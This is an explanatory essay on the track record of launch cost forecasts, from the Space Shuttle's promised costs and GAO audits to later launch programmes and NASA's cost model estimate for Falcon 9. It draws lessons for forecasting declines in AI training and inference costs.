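# What the track record of launch cost predictions teaches about forecasting AI cost declines

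## What exactly is predicted in a forecast of launch cost or AI cost?

A launch cost forecast is a prediction of what it will cost to put a payload into orbit, usually in dollars per kilogram to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. In the early 1970s NASA, the US space agency, argued that the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable crewed vehicle, would make access to orbit cheap. The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and cost many times what its backers had promised. By contrast, the private company SpaceX developed Falcon 9, which first launched in 2010, for a fraction of what NASA's cost model predicted. SpaceX is also developing Starship, a much larger rocket that it intends to reuse in full, and nobody yet knows what a routine flight will cost.

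Forecasts of AI cost are newer than forecasts of launch cost. Companies and governments now plan around guesses about what it will cost to train a model (to produce it by running enormous amounts of data through computers) and to use it afterwards. Most of the old launch predictions can now be compared with what happened, which may reveal mistakes that AI forecasters might be repeating. But "the cost of launch" and "the cost of AI" can each refer to many different costs. Even within one of these categories, costs can differ by a factor of ten, and some rise while others fall, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

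### Cost, price and the cost of one more

Launch cost is what the provider spends to put a payload into orbit. Launch price is what a customer pays, which can be far above or below the cost. In 1977 NASA set a fixed three-year price of $18 million per Shuttle launch for commercial and foreign customers. At the time, it projected an average cost of about $16 million per flight. By September 1980 that projection had risen 73 percent to $27.9 million, according to GAO (1982), the auditing office of the US Congress (all figures are in 1975 dollars). Because the price was fixed, anyone using it to track cost would have missed the increase.

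Cost itself splits in two. Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more flight: fuel, expendable hardware, some overtime. Average cost is total spending over a period divided by the number of flights, so it also carries the launch pads, the engineers and everything else that someone has to pay for whether or not anything flies. The two are tied together by simple arithmetic:

average cost = (fixed yearly cost ÷ units per year) + marginal cost

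In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Hanushek (1985), then deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave the Shuttle's average operating cost as $84 million a flight at 24 flights a year, $98 million at 18 and $126 million at 12, in 1982 dollars. Those figures fit the formula exactly, with a fixed cost of $1,008 million a year and a marginal cost of $42 million a flight. At 24 flights, each flight's share of the fixed cost is $42 million, and adding the marginal cost makes $84 million. Halving the flight rate (launches per year) to 12 with the same vehicle doubles that share to $84 million and raises the average to $126 million.

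The Shuttle's actual cost per flight varied much more than that. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) lists spending and flights for every year of the programme, in 2010 dollars. In 1985 NASA spent about $5.6 billion on the Shuttle and flew it nine times, or roughly $630 million a flight. In 1988, as the fleet returned to service after the Challenger accident, NASA spent about $5.5 billion and flew twice, or $2.75 billion a flight. John Shannon, who managed the programme in its last years, told Spaceflight Now that keeping it going cost about $2.4 billion a year, almost regardless of the number of flights.

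Hanushek gave the senators five estimates of the cost of a Shuttle flight in 1989, all assuming 24 flights that year. They ranged from $42 million, which counts only the operating cost of one more flight, to $150 million, which counts all past and future spending, including development. None of the five is wrong, because the right figure depends on the decision being made. The marginal cost is the one to use when deciding whether to add a flight, and the full average when deciding whether to have a Shuttle at all.

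The same formula works for AI. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 0.1 cents per answer to run (these numbers are invented). The average cost per answer is 10.1 cents over a billion answers and 0.2 cents over a hundred billion, while the marginal cost stays at 0.1 cents.

### Where the factor of 20 comes from

Probably the most quoted comparison of launch costs comes from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018) by Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center. Jones divided a Shuttle cost of about $1.5 billion a launch by a maximum payload of 27,500 kg and got $54,500 per kilogram. For Falcon 9, he divided an advertised price of $62 million by 22,800 kg and got $2,720 per kilogram, a twentyfold reduction.

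The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures measure different things. The Shuttle figure is an average cost over the whole programme, including development. The Falcon 9 figure is a list price, which doesn't tell an outsider what SpaceX spends. Defining the Shuttle's cost differently would change the comparison even if the Falcon 9 figure stayed the same.

There are several other figures for the cost of a Shuttle flight. Pielke's average for the operational years alone, 1982 to 2010, is $1.2 billion. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* (2012) puts the average cost of preparing and launching a mission in fiscal 2010 at about $775 million. A commonly quoted "incremental" cost for 2010 is roughly $400 million. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) cites a NASA estimate that cancelling a single flight would save $44.4 million, or about $63 million in 2010 dollars at the inflation rates in Pielke's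 table.

| What counts as the Shuttle's cost | $ million per flight | $ per kg | Ratio to Falcon 9's $2,720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme, development included | 1,500 | 54,500 | 20 |
| Operational years only | 1,200 | 43,600 | 16 |
| Preparing and launching a mission, 2010 | 775 | 28,200 | 10 |
| "Incremental" cost, 2010 | 400 | 14,500 | 5 |
| Saving from cancelling one flight, 1993 | 63 | 2,300 | 0.8 |

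The bottom row is a bit absurd because it makes the Shuttle look cheaper than Falcon 9. It compares the cost of one more Shuttle flight with a Falcon 9 price that also has to help cover the company's other costs. People also use the word "incremental" loosely. The $400 million figure is more than six times NASA's own marginal figure, so it must include some fixed costs. NASA said in 1993 that fixed costs made up about 90 percent of the operating cost of a flight, while the Congressional Budget Office had assumed half.

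The denominator of each fraction also depends on the mission. Brown (2026), in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle*, pointed out that Falcon 9's 22,800 kg is what it can lift when SpaceX discards the whole rocket. A booster that flies home has to keep some propellant for the trip, so it lifts less. Customers with small satellites can't buy at the bulk rate and pay SpaceX $7,000 per kilogram for a shared launch. For cargo to the International Space Station, where the Falcon 9 also has to carry a capsule, Jones found a reduction of only about a factor of 4. The Shuttle was also an unusually expensive starting point, and against the average launcher introduced between 1970 and 2000, Jones's reduction is a factor of 7.

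Launch got much cheaper on nearly all of these measures. But a forecast of "five times cheaper than the Shuttle" could be exactly right or off by a factor of four, depending on how cost is defined, which the forecast may not have specified.

### Four AI numbers that people mix up

The price per unit of compute is the cost of a given amount of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on owned or rented chips. The cost of the largest training run is the amount spent to produce the most ambitious model at the time. It may cover only the final run or all the research behind it, so two figures may not be comparable. The price per token is what a seller charges a customer for each fragment of a word that a finished model reads or writes. Running a finished model this way is called inference. The price of a fixed level of performance, or quality-adjusted price, is the lowest price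 available from any seller for work of a set standard, such as a given score on a science exam.

The training bill can rise while the other three fall, because it is the price of compute multiplied by the quantity used, and the developer chooses the quantity. If the price of compute falls by 30 percent in a year and the developer uses four times as much, the bill is 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, times what it was. Developers have a reason to keep buying more, since more compute generally makes a better model. Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the compute spent, so each gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Likewise, a satellite operator whose price per kilogram halves may well launch five times the mass and spend more on launch overall.

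The price of using the best model also differs from the price of meeting a fixed standard. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year while the price of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. They illustrate how both can be true with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next 1 percent of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so working at the new frontier costs ten times as much as before.

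A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower price for the same performance, because newer "reasoning" models write out long stretches of intermediate working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. A model with half the price per token that uses eight times as many tokens costs four times as much per question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the price of running the whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token, instead of comparing price lists. This still measured prices rather than costs, so they also looked separately at models whose weights anyone can download and run. Competition among the firms hosting those models should keep markups small, which makes their prices a better guide to the cost of providing the service.

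### Wright's law

Many cost forecasts lean on a regularity that the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936: each time cumulative output doubles, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage. As a formula,

c(x) = c₀ (x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, c₀ is the unit cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time x doubles.

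If the learning rate is 20 percent (b is about 0.32) and the tenth rocket costs $100 million, the twentieth costs $80 million, the fortieth $64 million and the eightieth about $51 million. Costs fall quickly at first because the early doublings require few additional rockets. Reaching $10 million at the same rate takes a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the starting cumulative output.

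Wright's law is easy to confuse with the average-cost formula, since in both of them more flights mean cheaper flights. In the average-cost formula, the savings come from spreading fixed costs over the units made this year, so they vanish as soon as the production rate drops. Under Wright's law, cost depends on all the units made so far, and a slow year only delays the next doubling of that total. Because the law doesn't include time, a forecaster who wants a cost for 2035 has to predict output first, and that prediction may be less reliable than the law itself.

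### Building the number up, or looking at the record

An engineering estimate starts from the parts of a design and assumptions about how people will use it. For the cost chapter of its Exploration Systems Architecture Study, a plan for vehicles to follow the Shuttle, NASA added up the costs of hardware, facilities, software, flight and launch operations, staff and reserves. It split production and operations costs into an annual fixed cost and a variable cost per flight, so that planners could see the effect of different flight rates. Only this approach can show which part of a design is expensive, but it misses anything the estimators didn't list, such as a redesign nobody has thought of yet.

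A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the design and looks at how similar projects turned out. GAO's *NASA Program Costs* (1992) compared initial and current cost estimates for 29 NASA programmes and found that 25 needed more money than NASA had first told Congress. The median change was a 77 percent increase, and the range ran from a 44 percent decrease to a 426 percent increase. Someone given a new NASA estimate of $1 billion could therefore take $1.77 billion as a first guess, with a range from about $0.6 billion to $5.3 billion. This method depends on the new project being similar to the old ones. A record of NASA programmes is a decent guide to the next NASA programme, but it's much less clear how useful it is for a private company working under different contracts.

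### How wrong is wrong?

The natural way to score forecasts like these is to divide the larger of the forecast and the outcome by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 10 and 1,000 both score 10, because each is off by a factor of ten. Subtraction and percentage error work poorly because they treat these two misses differently. The first forecast is off by 90, or 90 percent, and the second by 900, or 900 percent.

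Ratios also suit these forecasts because people build them mostly by multiplying and dividing. Cost per kilogram is yearly spending divided by flights per year and by kilograms per flight. If a forecaster is too hopeful by a factor of two on each of the three, the answer is off by a factor of eight, even though no single assumption looked unreasonable. Errors can also offset each other. In 1992 Pielke and his colleague Rad Byerly used eight years of Shuttle experience to project the average cost of a flight from 1991 to 2010. They overestimated flights by a factor of 1.7 (8 a year, against 4.7) and spending by a factor of 1.3 ($6.2 billion a year, against $4.7 billion). The first error lowered the projected cost per flight and the second raised it, so the projection of $800 million, against an actual $1 billion, was off by only about 1.3.

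A difference between yearly rates compounds each year. Suppose one forecaster expects the price of a fixed level of AI performance to fall fivefold a year and another expects tenfold, the two ends of the range Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their forecasts will differ by a factor of 2 after one year and a factor of 8 after three.

A launch cost forecast can be checked only against an outcome that measures the same kind of cost. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), Pielke recalled that NASA had once talked of a marginal cost of about $15 million a launch, whereas the Shuttle's average cost ended up at about $1.5 billion. This hundredfold gap compares a marginal cost with an average one. The $15 million, in early-1970s money, is around $65 million in 2010 dollars. That is almost exactly what NASA estimated in 1993 that it would save by cancelling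 a flight, which is a measure of marginal cost. If NASA's accounting is right, the forecast was close to perfect.

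## What was promised for the Space Shuttle, and why did each flight cost so much more?

NASA may have forecast the marginal cost of a Shuttle flight almost perfectly, but the average cost was $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, depending on whether development is included. Most of the gap comes from the forecast of how many flights a year the United States would want and how many NASA could manage, which had little to do with rocket design.

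### A forecast built on wish lists

In 1970 the White House budget office asked NASA to show that savings from the Shuttle would repay the cost of developing it. It also told NASA to discount future money at 10 percent a year, because a dollar spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. At that rate a dollar in 1980 is worth 42 cents in 1971, and a dollar in 1990 only 16 cents. Discounting therefore reduces the value of savings in the 1980s relative to spending in the 1970s, and the easiest way to offset this is to assume more flights. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999), a history published by NASA, reproduces the budget office's August 1969 comparison of the Shuttle with the Titan III, an expendable rocket. The Shuttle's rate of return was 1.5 percent at 28 flights a year and 9 percent at 55.

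NASA hired three firms to make its case. The Aerospace Corporation collected lists of what NASA, the Air Force and a commercial satellite company hoped to launch between 1978 and 1990, and estimated the cost of each payload based on past spacecraft. Lockheed estimated how much cheaper satellites might become if the Shuttle carried them. Mathematica used this work in a cost-benefit analysis directed by Klaus Heiss and the firm's founder, the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

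Their first report, in May 1971, covered a fully reusable Shuttle with a winged booster carrying a winged orbiter, each flown back to a runway by its own crew. This Shuttle would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, in 1970 dollars, and $4.6 million for each additional flight. A flight on a Delta, a rocket with about a thirteenth of the Shuttle's capacity, cost $5.4 million. The main list of missions called for 736 Shuttle flights in 13 years, or 57 a year, and the Shuttle would break even at 39 a year.

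Cheaper launches alone would not have paid for the Shuttle's development. The Aerospace Corporation estimated that launches, with development included, would cost $18.3 billion using the Shuttle and $14.7 billion using existing rockets. The Shuttle would save $14 billion overall only because payload costs would fall from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion. Satellite makers were supposed to stop minimizing weight, build from heavier standard parts, and let astronauts repair satellites in orbit or bring them home for refurbishment, but nobody had yet built satellites this way.

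### Cheaper to build, dearer to fly

The fully reusable Shuttle would have needed about $2 billion in its most expensive year, but the budget office would accept only about $1 billion. NASA and its contractors therefore drew up designs that discarded more of the vehicle. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, compared Shuttle designs that would cost $6.9 billion to $14 billion to develop and equip, and from $4.5 million to over $15 million per flight. They also considered a small glider launched on an expendable rocket. This option would be cheap to develop but would cost more than $30 million per flight.

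To choose among these, they calculated how large an investment each cost per flight would justify, given a number of flights and a discount rate. The best design was the one whose required investment fell furthest below that limit. *Space Shuttle* (Theurer 1976), a case study by an Air Force officer who had worked on the Shuttle as an operations planner, gives an example. A vehicle that needed no investment would match existing rockets if it cost $13.1 million a flight. One that cost $5 million a flight would justify investing about $9 billion, and even free flights would justify only $15 billion.

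Two designs came out about equal, and NASA chose the one with less technical risk and a lower peak budget. It had a reusable orbiter, a disposable fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The design won approval in early 1972, based on estimates of $5.15 billion for development and $10.45 million per flight, in 1971 dollars. Heiss and Morgenstern concluded this Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year. They expected 514 flights between 1979 and 1990 without certain military missions, and 624 with them.

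In the tables for the 514-flight programme, launch costs including development total $12.2 billion for the Shuttle and the same for existing rockets. Essentially the whole projected saving, about $7.3 billion, comes from cheaper satellites.

Heiss and Morgenstern accounted for uncertainty in their analysis. They estimated that developing and equipping the chosen type of Shuttle would cost $7.5 billion, with a standard deviation of $960 million, and they tried discount rates from 5 to 15 percent. Theurer concluded that the discount rate mattered far more than any of the engineering estimates. But Heiss and Morgenstern only examined flight rates from 38 to 70 a year, and the Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. Analysts who vary an assumption in this way learn how much it matters only within the range they try.

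### What the auditors found in 1973

In March 1972 NASA said that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion compared with existing rockets, assuming 581 flights by 1990. Senator Walter Mondale asked GAO to check the estimate, and GAO reported its findings in *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* (1973). During the audit, NASA gave GAO a new forecast with 779 flights and savings of $16 billion. The auditors had no time to review it, but they noticed that nearly all the extra savings again came from payloads.

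| Forecast | Shuttle flights | Flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heiss and Morgenstern, May 1971 | 736 (1978–1990) | 57 |
| Heiss and Morgenstern, January 1972 | 514 or 624 (1979–1990) | 43 or 52 |
| NASA, March 1972 | 581 (1979–1990) | 48 |
| NASA, April 1973 | 779 (to 1991) | 60 to 65 |
| Outcome, from Pielke's table | 37 (1981–1990) | 3.7 |

Several of the nine issues GAO raised with the March 1972 estimate concerned how hard the Shuttle would be to operate. NASA expected to launch it with fewer people than the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC needed, and to maintain it with roughly the workforce of a C-5A, a military transport plane that cost less than half as much to buy. NASA assumed that 99.5 percent of missions would succeed from the start, while GAO thought an average of 97 percent was more realistic. NASA also planned for five orbiters and expected to lose no more than one in the first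 1,000 flights, but it lost two in fewer than 120. In GAO's three imperfect comparisons, the loss rates of airliners and the X-15 rocket plane implied one or two lost orbiters in 581 flights, and that of the F-111 fighter-bomber implied about twelve.

Other objections concerned items that NASA had left out or priced too optimistically. The estimate left out the orbiter's hydraulic system, which GAO put at $58 million, and included the cost of running only one launch site, although NASA planned two. Engineering support during the operational years might add more than $1 billion. The throwaway tank, which NASA would have to buy again for every flight, could cost twice as much as NASA thought. Some corrections favored the Shuttle. NASA had missed about $200 million in bulk discounts on its parts, and it might have understated the cost of developing better expendable rockets by $1 billion.

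NASA responded to several of these points by saying that its contingency fund would cover them. GAO replied that a fund already committed to known problems might have nothing left for surprises. NASA's administrator also rejected overruns on other large projects as evidence about the Shuttle, arguing that NASA had completed Apollo, its moon programme, without an overrun. According to Heppenheimer, the estimate for Apollo was $12 billion in mid-1963, and the cost had reached $21.35 billion by the first landing.

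Even using NASA's own cost estimates, the economic case was weak. Discounted at 10 percent, the programme to 1990 would cost $14.4 billion with the Shuttle, $14.2 billion with existing rockets and $13.4 billion with improved expendable ones. The Shuttle became the cheapest option only when the auditors extended the comparison to 2020, which meant assuming it would fly at a steady rate for forty years.

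They also recalculated NASA's best-known number, a launch cost of $160 per pound, and got $3,500 on the 581-flight plan. NASA had divided the $10.45 million cost of a flight by a full load of 65,000 pounds, but the average load in its own plan was only about 12 percent of capacity, which raises the cost per pound roughly eightfold. Including the cost of developing and buying the Shuttle raises it by a further factor of 2.7. All of this was visible eight years before the first launch, in a plan that still assumed 48 flights a year. GAO recommended that Congress decide about the Shuttle on grounds other than economics and judge for itself whether the planned missions were realistic.

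### Splitting a fifteenfold error

As Pielke recalled for Michigan Public, the Shuttle was supposed to fly 48 times a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million per flight. Pielke lists the Shuttle's 1971 budget as $78.5 million in 1971 dollars and $348 million in 2010 dollars, or 4.43 times as much. At that rate, $15 million becomes about $66.5 million, and 48 flights would cost $3.2 billion a year. From 1991 to 2010, NASA spent an average of $4.7 billion a year on the Shuttle and flew it an average of 4.7 times a year, so each flight cost $1 billion on average, about 15 times what was promised.

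Since cost per flight is yearly spending divided by flights per year, the error splits into two ratios:

1,000 ÷ 66.5 = (48 ÷ 4.7) × (4.7 ÷ 3.2)

15 ≈ 10.2 × 1.5

NASA spent about half as much again as the promise implied, and flew about a tenth as often.

This split makes the promise look more accurate than it was, because it assumes that NASA would still have spent $4.7 billion a year at 48 flights a year, or $98 million a flight. But each extra flight needs another tank, more propellant and more work on the boosters. Suppose the 43 extra flights had each cost $63 million, NASA's 1993 marginal figure in 2010 dollars. Yearly spending would then have been $7.4 billion, or about $155 million a flight. That is 2.3 times the promise, and the low flight rate accounts for the remaining factor of 6.5.

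The higher the marginal cost, the less of the overrun the low flight rate explains. After the Challenger accident, the Congressional Budget Office used a marginal cost of $65 million a flight in *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s*. If that is in mid-1980s dollars, it is about $115 million in 2010 dollars, and at 48 flights a year each flight would have cost around $200 million, three times what was promised. Even that estimate may be too low, because flying ten times as often would have required more orbiters and workshops.

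The example also compares a promised marginal cost with an actual average cost. GAO's 1973 figures allow a fairer comparison, because development costs can be counted in both the plan and the outcome. NASA planned to spend $16.1 billion on launch through 1990, or about $71 billion in 2010 dollars, and fly 581 times, which works out to $123 million a flight. Pielke's table shows $98 billion spent by the end of 1990 for 37 flights, or nearly $2.7 billion each. The totals don't cover exactly the same things, since NASA's plan included a reusable "space tug" for higher orbits that it never built. The pattern is still the same, with spending about 1.4 times the plan and about a sixteenth as many flights.

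The marginal cost forecast looks a little worse if one starts from the $10.45 million that NASA used in 1972, which is about $46 million in 2010 dollars. NASA's 1993 figure is 1.4 times that, a small error compared with the shortfall in flights.

### Paying for a fleet that stays on the ground

In 1997 NASA flew the Shuttle eight times and spent $4.1 billion on it, in 2010 dollars. In 2004, with the fleet grounded after the loss of Columbia, it flew no missions and spent $5.0 billion. Some of that presumably went toward preparing to fly again, but a year without launches saved very little.

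The other year without a flight, 1987, is a worse guide to fixed costs because its $9.4 billion total includes money for an orbiter to replace Challenger. The orbiter cost about $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. If all of that was in the 1987 total, the rest of the year's spending was around $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, close to the figures for 1986 and 1988.

NASA's accounts left out much of the fixed cost. According to GAO, NASA's average of $413.5 million for a flight in 1993 excluded the $30.2 billion already spent on development and more than $1 billion a year for upgrades.

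Most of the fixed cost came from paying people. Some 20,000 NASA and contractor employees had been needed to prepare and launch the Saturn V moon rocket. George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight office, hoped the Shuttle would check its own systems and report faults, much as airliners were starting to do. In 1969 he said this might be a harder problem than the engines or the heat shield. If the automation fell short, NASA would have to keep thousands of specialists on the payroll between flights, since it could hardly dismiss them after one launch and rehire them for the next.

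### Why the Shuttle flew so seldom

Designers had expected to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight in as little as two weeks. Earlier hardware gave them some basis for this. The X-15 rocket plane had made 198 powered flights, sometimes with only six working days between them, and an Apollo engine called the J-2 had run for 6.5 hours over 103 starts without an overhaul. But the X-15 never reached orbital speed, so it didn't face the heat of a return from orbit. The Shuttle's main engines also had to work at more than three times the pressure of Apollo's. Each engine's hydrogen pump was to produce about 75,000 horsepower in a unit the size of an outboard motor, with a red-hot turbine a few feet from liquid hydrogen.

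NASA planned for the Shuttle's main engines to last 100 starts, but technicians routinely removed them for inspection between flights. They also had to check the more than 20,000 fragile tiles of the orbiter's heat shield and replace the damaged ones. This work added to the cost of each flight, but its larger effect was to limit the number of flights, which left fewer missions to share the fixed costs.

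The budget ceiling had made the heat shield harder to maintain. Heppenheimer explains that designers in 1970 and 1971 favoured a titanium orbiter. Titanium can withstand 650 °F, against 300 °F for aluminium, so parts of the upper surface would have needed no protection, and the rest could have had a thinner heat shield that was cheaper to refurbish between missions. But titanium structures cost up to three times as much to build and were riskier to develop, so the ceiling pushed NASA towards aluminium.

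The disposable tank was another way to reduce development costs, though its supporters didn't always expect it to make flights more expensive. Grumman, one of the contractors, calculated that moving the orbiter's hydrogen into disposable tanks would cut development costs from $7.8 billion to $6.5 billion and also lower the cost of a flight from $4.29 million to $4.22 million. It expected savings on propellant and on refurbishing a simpler booster to more than cover the cost of new tanks for each flight.

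Accidents explain only part of the shortfall. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 stopped flights for more than two years, and afterwards the government moved commercial satellites and many military ones back to expendable rockets. But even in 1985, its best year and the year before the accident, NASA flew the Shuttle only nine times, less than a fifth as often as it had promised. Leaving out 2003 to 2005, which the Columbia accident disrupted, raises the average for 1991 to 2010 only from 4.7 flights a year to 5.4.

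The Shuttle might not have had enough to carry in any case. Bob Thompson, who ran the programme from 1970 until after the first flight, told Michigan Public that the vehicle had turned out as he and his colleagues envisioned, but that early cost projections had relied on an unrealistically high number of missions.

### Who said so beforehand

Some of the earliest doubters worked in the budget office. William Niskanen, the economist who headed its evaluation division, said that NASA's mission forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there," according to Heppenheimer. Heiss and Morgenstern had defended their flight rate by noting that American launches from 1964 to 1969 were equivalent to 51 Shuttle flights a year. But NASA had much larger budgets in those years, and the Air Force had launched many small Corona spy satellites, which it was about to replace with a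 few big ones. Niskanen also doubted that satellite makers would relax their designs, because they had already learned to make satellites small and reliable. His colleague Donald Rice thought the projected cost of $4.6 million per flight was "absurd."

Ralph Lapp, a physicist and leading critic of the Shuttle, examined how much it could save NASA. From 1964 to 1971, the agency had spent an average of about $130 million a year on expendable rockets, or 2.9 percent of its budget. Even if Shuttle launches had been free, saving that amount each year would have taken decades to repay the investment.

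Two NASA managers recalled in 1984 that the satellite owners they consulted had little interest in the services that were supposed to produce the payload savings. The owners didn't want worn-out satellites back, and they thought that unfolding solar panels for a test in low orbit and then refolding them would add risk. The managers were speaking after the Shuttle had begun to disappoint, so their recollections are weaker evidence than what Niskanen and Lapp said at the time.

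*Prophets of science fiction*, in The Space Review, credits two writers outside government with seeing the problem early. In February 1973 Brian O'Leary, a former scientist-astronaut, pointed out that NASA had recently been launching only 12,000 pounds of uncrewed civilian payload into Earth orbit each year, less than a fifth of one full Shuttle load. Satellites were also lasting longer, so fewer would need replacing. In 1974 David Baker, who had worked on Apollo, objected that NASA was counting as payload the extra rocket stage many satellites needed to go beyond the Shuttle's low orbit. For a proposed mission to Uranus, the launch cost was $218 per pound if the stage counted as payload and $4,560 per pound if only the spacecraft did.

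These critics counted the payloads and asked who would pay for them, which mostly didn't require knowing whether the tiles or engines would work. Budget officials largely accepted NASA's view that a cheap, reusable vehicle was technically possible, and the critics who did predict engineering costs were sometimes wrong. O'Leary expected development to overrun by 30 to 50 percent, partly because GAO had found that large government projects typically overran by 40 percent. The actual overrun was 17 percent, far below the median increase of 77 percent that GAO later found across NASA's programmes. He also wrongly expected the Shuttle to become mainly a military vehicle.

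The Shuttle's good development record may have encouraged confidence in the other forecasts for it. In 1976 Theurer wrote that the evidence pointed to a Shuttle "on time, on target, on cost", and took four years of successful development as a sign that the economic analysis had been sound. But those years had tested only the cost of building the vehicle. NASA had not worked out the total cost of operating the Shuttle when GAO reviewed the programme again, while Congress was deciding how many orbiters to buy. In 1980, a year before the first launch, NASA was still predicting 40 to 50 flights a year.

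## Why did forecasters fail to see Falcon 9 coming?

The Shuttle was the first of several American programmes that promised cheap launches and failed to deliver them. The government backed three more between 1985 and the early 2000s. Two never flew a vehicle, and the third produced reliable rockets that cost far more than planned. When Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, a forecaster judging it by this record would have expected it to run late, overspend and perhaps never reach orbit.

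### The programmes between the Shuttle and Falcon

The Defense Department and NASA set up the National Aero-Space Plane programme in 1985 to develop a vehicle that would take off from a runway, reach orbit without dropping any stages, and land on a runway. For much of the climb, its engines would use oxygen from the air instead of from a tank. In 1986 officials estimated that an experimental version, the X-30, would cost $3.1 billion to develop and test. By 1992 contractors' estimates had reached as much as $17 billion, according to GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992), more than four times the original figure after adjusting for inflation. Officials admitted that the first estimate was not based on a detailed cost analysis. It was based on a vehicle weighing 50,000 pounds, about a seventh of the weight they were aiming for by 1992.

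Supporters of the X-30 spaceplane said its technology would make launches cheaper, but the Defense Department couldn't quantify the costs and benefits of an operational vehicle. Congress cut the program's budget partly for that reason, and nobody built the X-30.

NASA next tried to reduce launch costs from $10,000 per pound on the Shuttle to $1,000, or about $2,200 per kilogram. In 1996 it agreed with Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, an uncrewed test vehicle that would not reach orbit. Lockheed Martin hoped to follow it with VentureStar, a reusable single-stage launcher that it would operate commercially. NASA stopped funding the X-33 in February 2001, and Lockheed Martin never built VentureStar. In June 2001 GAO told Congress that a composite fuel tank had failed in testing, the first flight had slipped from March 1999 to October 2003, and finishing the X-33 would have raised its cost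 from $1.1 billion to about $1.6 billion.

NASA's target of $1,000 per pound turned out to be reasonable, though NASA was wrong about what kind of vehicle would meet it. Falcon 9 cost $2,720 per kilogram in 2018, or about $1,230 per pound. Adjusted for inflation since 1996, the target was about $1,600 per pound by then.

The Air Force was more cautious with its Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme, which began in 1995. It supported two families of throwaway rockets, Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV, and aimed to make launches 25 to 50 percent cheaper than on older rockets. In 1998 it bought 28 launches for $2.03 billion, or about $73 million each. As GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2008) explains, that price was based on the expectation that commercial customers would help pay the companies' fixed costs. But the commercial market collapsed in the late 1990s.

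By 2004 the programme's expected cost had risen by $13.3 billion from a baseline of $18.8 billion. GAO's *Defense Space Activities* (2004) attributes $7.8 billion of that to price increases caused by the missing commercial customers. Defense officials also cut the planned number of launches from 181 to 137. The estimated average cost per launch rose by 29 percent, mainly because of this cut, on top of an earlier 77 percent increase. The cut alone would have raised the average by 32 percent if it had saved no money. As with the Shuttle, much of the error came from overestimating how many launches would share the fixed costs.

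Officials still said they were meeting their savings goal. In May 2004 they estimated savings of 51.4 percent over the older rockets, but GAO couldn't verify that figure. A later White House assessment put the savings at about 40 percent. A programme can badly overrun its budget and still be cheaper than what it replaced. But these percentages depend on what the old rockets would have cost if the Air Force had kept buying them, which nobody can observe.

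In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket operations in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). When the programme exceeded its cost limits again in 2012, the Air Force began looking for other suppliers, including SpaceX, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

This history was a good reason to doubt SpaceX, though it was less relevant than it looked. The X-30 and X-33 depended on technology that nobody had made work. Falcon 9 was a two-stage kerosene rocket, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told Congress that the company concentrated on "simple, proven designs". *Statement of Gwynne Shotwell* (2011) attributes the company's main savings to how it organized the work, which the earlier failures had hardly tested.

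### How NASA's cost model works

The best-known estimate that Falcon 9 proved wrong came from the NASA-Air Force Cost Model, or NAFCOM. This was NASA's main tool for estimating the cost of space hardware before anyone built it. NAFCOM is a parametric model, which means that its equations link the costs of past projects to features that an estimator can measure or judge in advance. In the simplest kind of equation, cost depends on weight:

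cost = a × (weight)^b

The model's builders choose a and b to fit the past projects. If b were 0.5 (an invented value), a part four times as heavy would cost twice as much. The value of a depends on the type of part, since a pound of electronics costs much more than a pound of fuel tank. NAFCOM's more complex equations also include manufacturing methods, testing, management and how closely the government supervises the contractor.

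This method combines an engineering estimate with an outside view. The estimator adds up the costs of a new design's parts, but bases each part's cost on the record of earlier projects. By 2011 that record covered 149 missions, all of them NASA or Air Force projects, according to McAfee, Culver and Naderi's *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)* (2011).

The three also described how NAFCOM's developers had checked its accuracy for launch vehicles. The developers compared its estimates with the actual costs of three Saturn stages, the Shuttle orbiter, and the Shuttle's solid rocket motor and booster, all of which were already in the database. This check can show whether the equations fit government rockets, but it gives almost no information about a rocket that a private company develops with its own money.

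### The $4 billion estimate

In late 2010 NASA used a cost model called NAFCOM to estimate the cost of developing Falcon 9. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives $3,977 million for NASA's traditional approach and $1,695 million for a more commercial one. (The detailed table gives $1,659 million for the second, so one of the two figures may have swapped digits.) SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that contributed to Falcon 9's design. NASA verified both figures, according to its *Commercial Market Assessment for Crew and Cargo Systems* (2011).

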